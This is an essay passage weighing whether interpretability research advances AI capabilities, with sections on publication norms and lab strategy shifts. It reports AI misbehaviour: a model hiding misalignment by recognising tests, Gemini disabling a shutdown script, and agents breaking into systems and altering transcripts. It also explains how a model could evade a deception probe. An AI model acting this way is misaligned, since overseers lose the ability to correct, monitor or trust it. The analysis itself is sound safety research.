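The team needed to know that the model's activations contain information about whether a claim is true, and where to read it. They didn't need to know how the model computes that information, so they didn't use a circuit. Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful requests didn't need one either. A second model that checks the facts could also provide the reward, but running it on every claim takes much more compute than running a probe. The fair test is therefore to use the same amount of compute for both kinds of reward and compare the models they produce. That test wouldn't settle whether it is wise to train a model on signals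 that might otherwise be used to monitor it.

### When one repair makes a model safer and more useful

The Qwen edit and Goodfire's training both fixed faults that affected reliability as well as performance. Such overlap is common. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that familiar names switch off. If a name is familiar but the model knows little about the person, these features may switch off too early and the model makes something up. Fixing that would make the model both more honest and more useful.

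Even when interpretability research finds the cause of a problem, the repair may not depend on that finding. Models trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to trace this to a few features, one of which is associated with toxic characters. But ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo the damage, and someone could have tried that without looking inside the model. The features were more useful for explaining the problem, and perhaps for detecting it early.

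Understanding may matter more when no good examples are available. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one of their model's 64 layers with random noise until the model could solve almost nothing. The Rio Times reports that the model, told only that some values were corrupted, found the damaged block and wrote new values without looking at the originals. The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on image tests, although the model had used only text problems to find the repair. Real faults are rarely confined to one block.

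### The case that the contribution has been small

None of these cases comes close to explaining the progress of the past few years. Developers have trained larger models on more and better data, and have improved the methods they use after the initial training. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Even if Hyena's 20% saving had held for the largest models, it would amount to

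$$8 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 2.6$$

months of progress at that rate, and induction heads would deserve only part of the credit.

The field's practical record also makes a large hidden contribution less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that attempts to use feature maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. That judgement is about usefulness in general, but if researchers often failed to make these tools useful, it would be surprising if the same tools had driven much of the progress elsewhere.

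In one counterexample, an observation about the inside of language models led to a better way of running them. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues noticed that many attention heads attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of their content. A head's attention has to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to look at must still put its attention somewhere. Models broke down on long texts when the software dropped the first tokens to save memory, and keeping four of them fixed the problem. OpenAI made a related change in its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, which give each head a learned way to attend to nothing. Many people wouldn't call this research interpretability, so whether it counts as spillover from the field depends on where one draws the field's boundary.

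The published record could also understate or overstate how much interpretability has improved capabilities. A company that got a large gain from interpretability might keep it secret, while a company that sells interpretability has a strong incentive to publish one. Most of the record comes from when people did the analysis by hand, so if AI agents can now do it in hours, the weak record so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

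### How to measure it

Estimating how long an improvement would have taken without an interpretability finding is more informative than counting citations, because a paper can cite a finding it didn't need. If someone else would have designed a test like the induction task six months later, then the research on induction heads contributed a six-month head start on H3, not everything that H3 made possible.

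An experiment could directly measure how much interpretability contributes to repairing models. Several teams or AI agents would get the same faulty model and compute budget. Some could see the model's activations and weights, others could see only its answers, and others would use ordinary fine-tuning. The unedited model would need the best available temperature and other settings, or part of the measured gain would come from a poor baseline. Kundu's temperature control is a small version of this check, and it considerably changed the interpretation of the result. The test should also include models with several kinds of fault, because a loop that affects nine answers in ten is unusually easy to find.

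Developers could run a similar trial on their own staff by giving interpretability tools to randomly chosen teams and comparing how quickly teams with and without the tools fix faults or improve a model. Improvements to architecture would be harder to study this way because they are few and take years to spread. The best evidence on those would be developers' own records of which ideas they tried, where the ideas came from, and how much training compute each one saved in the final model.

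## Can the safety benefits be had without the capability gains?

Interpretability research has probably added little to AI capabilities so far, but that could change as the tools improve. Researchers who worry about speeding up AI development could keep some results private, or choose problems whose solutions would do little to help build a stronger model. Others doubt either would work, because they think understanding a network and improving it take much the same knowledge.

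### Should researchers publish what they find?

The H3 layer, whose design was influenced by research on induction heads, helped start a debate about secrecy. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, the layer was one of the reasons why Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* In their view, whether to publish a result depends mainly on how easily it advances alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) compared with how much it advances capabilities. They worry particularly about foundational findings, because a better understanding of networks often suggests ways to improve them.

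Several of the replies favoured openness. According to one, publishing helps safety more in relative terms because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. Suppose 50 people work on interpretability and 5,000 on capabilities, each for 2,000 hours a year. A paper that saves each field 1,000 hours saves 1% of a year's work in interpretability but only 0.01% in capabilities. The argument is weaker for a tool that everyone uses, because if it saves each person 20 hours a year, both fields speed up by 1%.

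Another reply quotes the writer 1a3orn, who defends open tools even though they would probably increase capabilities. 1a3orn argues that software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models five years from now. James Payor was more pessimistic. He thinks developers tend to use a better understanding of their models to build something larger or more complicated that nobody understands, and he would rather researchers shared their ideas within a small circle.

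A small circle would also catch fewer mistakes. Miller and colleagues could show how much the indirect-object circuit's score depends on the type of ablation only because Wang and colleagues had published the circuit in detail.

The track record of interpretability research favours publishing, but not decisively. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that no advance credited to interpretability was known to have contributed to state-of-the-art models. Chan didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything, because so few advances last that the record is weak evidence, and one that did last could matter a great deal. For example, if one paper in 200 had a large effect, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 50.

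One commenter would withhold a result only because of a specific suspicion about it, as physicists once did with some nuclear research, and not out of general caution. That seems the right default on present evidence. It requires someone to say what a capabilities researcher would do with the result, which is more useful than debating whether interpretability as a whole is dangerous.

### Does understanding always help both?

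A more basic objection is that interpretability has been harmless only because it doesn't yet work well. Arguing that "it's all one tech tree", another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post imagined a tool that explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, so completely that someone could rewrite its strategy by hand as ordinary code. Such a tool would surely help people build stronger systems. The commenter thought that tools falling far short of it would be safe to publish but would do little for alignment.

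The Qwen repair is weak evidence against this, because Astra's deeper analysis worked no better than Claude's simpler changes to the output, though the commenter would call both methods shallow.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a better counterexample, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had fallen to 0%, mostly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that ambitious reverse-engineering was of essentially no use here.

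This finding made the tests more informative, and it's hard to see how it would make a model more capable. But the general technique, subtracting a direction to change behaviour, would work for many other purposes. So the knowledge may well be general, as the commenter says, but particular uses of it help safety much more than capabilities, and a researcher can choose which uses to pursue.

Misuse is another reason for caution, besides capability gains. Shone and Dunlap also examined open models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how. A developer who relies on these methods needs to know that, but an attacker could use the same information to recover the knowledge.

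### One decision, worked through

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation matches the original. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

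Anthropic also released the training code and ready-made NLAs for popular open models, so anyone with the hardware for those models could use the tool at once. Making an NLA for Kimi K2 would be much harder, because it would mean training two copies of a trillion-parameter model. At the 16 bytes per weight assumed earlier, that would take about 400 GPUs with 80 GB each. Training only a small part of each copy might reduce this number, but large laboratories would still have a big advantage.

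The tool would probably save capabilities researchers some time in debugging. Its descriptions might show what a model was representing when it got a problem wrong, which could help researchers choose better training data. But they can already study a model's written reasoning and its mistakes, and the tool doesn't reveal a new architecture or a cheaper way to train. The gain could grow if AI agents read the descriptions in bulk.

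Safety researchers would have lost more if Anthropic had kept the tool private. AI agents with NLAs did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. Outsiders also need the code to check whether the tool is reliable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model writing the descriptions may make things up.

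Releasing both the paper and the code seems right in this case. With only the paper, a well-staffed laboratory could probably rebuild the tool, but a small group of auditors might not manage it. Withholding the code would therefore mainly affect the people least able to speed up AI development. The conclusion would be different for an analysis of attention that led to a 20% cut in training compute, because a leading developer could use the finding in its next model and most safety work would lose little without it.

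### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Researchers can avoid some of these decisions by choosing different problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In its new approach, which Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a safety problem and measure progress on a "proxy task", a test that they can run on today's models. One such task is to find a hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model.

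Ambitious work, both its own and other people's, had disappointed the team. Dictionaries still had large errors, with no sign of improvement. Models compensated for ablated parts, which made causal tests harder to interpret. Models built to be readable seemed unlikely to become cheap enough for frontier use. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested.

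Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, they read its written reasoning, which seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to look inside it.

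These choices favour safety but don't guarantee low spillover into capabilities. One project the team supervised dealt with training data in which every example contains a misleading cue. The researchers removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model couldn't learn to rely on those concepts. This can prevent the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows narrow training. But misleading cues also make models less accurate on new data, so a developer with no interest in safety might want the same method.

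One commenter on the announcement raised a more fundamental objection. They argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. If the first and third are right, open-ended research may lead to both the best safety ideas and the most spillover into capabilities.

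*The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability tools must compete with simpler methods with lower overheads, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. The shutdown case partly supports this worry, because changing the prompt solved the problem without showing how the model weighs conflicting instructions. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by requiring a prediction of an intervention's effect. Such tasks would also be a fair test for circuits, and arguably a better one than faithfulness scores.

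### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The interpretability team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't verbalise and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research into how models think and generalise.

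The reasons differ somewhat from DeepMind's. DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour by reading its reasoning, but Lindsey worries that this will become less reliable as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

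A company can also try to favour safety by slowing its capabilities work rather than keeping safety research secret. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses how safe and monitorable a significant new algorithm is before using it in training. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Vishal Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that it also has a 14-day experimental period before it uses a new model for capabilities research. These are the company's own claims, but if it does what it says, these measures should affect the relative speed of safety research more than keeping one interpretability paper private would.

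### Who will pay for circuits in the largest models?

The two changes make a complete circuit map of a trillion-parameter model less likely in the near future. Both teams have access to frontier models and the computers to run them, which most academics lack. A large company could afford the estimated $1.1 million for a cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K2, or $11 million to label its neurons, but it would need to assign skilled staff to a project that might produce nothing useful within 18 months.

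The field is small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts pragmatic interpretability at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after the early successes with feature dictionaries. Spending $11 million on labels for one model would use a large share of a budget that size.

Neither team has given up on circuits, however. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool wherever someone has already trained the transcoders. The most likely work on the largest models is therefore narrow, such as tracing one bad decision after an incident. That could change if other groups confirm, on models like K3, Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, because analysts could then start without a dictionary.

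Commercial money might fill the gap. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. But customers will mostly pay for better models, so this funding would strengthen the link with capabilities. Some researchers would welcome a stronger link. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts urges researchers to seek methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and cites the study of attention sinks as analysis that led to better models.

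### Training on what the tools measure

Once researchers can read something inside a model, they can also train the model to change the reading. This could make the reading useless. Suppose a probe measures an intention to deceive as

$$s = w^\top h,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ is a direction of length one. The model represents the intention as a vector of length one along $w$, so $s = 1$. If training penalises $s$, the model could lower it to zero by giving up the intention. It could also move the intention to a direction at right angles to $w$ and learn to read it from there. K2's residual stream has plenty of room for this. Training favours whichever change lowers the penalty more easily, and the probe reads zero in both cases.

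This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues warn of the same problem in research. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

There are reasonable arguments for training on such signals anyway. Training on outputs can also teach a model to look well-behaved, so it has the same weakness. Some results are also easy to check without the probe. For example, Goodfire used readings of a model's activations to reduce invented facts, and anyone can compare the model's claims with other sources. A developer could also take the readings from a frozen copy of the original model, which training can't alter, and reserve some probes for testing. Either precaution could fail, because the trained model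 might learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, and the reserved probes might fail for the same reasons as the others.

The case for such training is therefore strongest where an independent check exists. Hidden intentions can rarely be checked independently, so it would be wise to keep the best monitors for them out of training.

Developers can put some selection pressure on a signal even if they never use it as a reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. These signs need not come from inside the model, but selecting on internal signs would create the same kind of pressure. If a developer tried eight versions of a run and kept the one with the fewest warnings, it would be selecting partly for whatever avoids warnings. That pressure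 is much weaker than a penalty at every training step, because a choice among eight versions carries at most three bits of information.

### Who gets to look inside?

Outsiders who want to study a closed model depend on its developer, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

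The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry argues that nobody examined the model's internals, though he accepts that the tools for studying such a long and complicated episode are still immature.

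Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require redactions in a few narrow categories.

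However, the agreement excludes details of the models' architecture. This matters more for circuit analysis than for reading transcripts, because an analyst needs to know a model's components and connections before testing any of them. The restriction protects trade secrets and probably limits capability spillover, but it may prevent outsiders from checking a circuit.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training checkpoints. It can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes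 such limits partly to the labs' need to protect intellectual property.

Goodfire's part is the closest to circuit analysis. Its researchers will study model internals to monitor, debug and align training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement gives outsiders access to a frontier model's internals, but debugging a training run can make the model more capable as well as safer.
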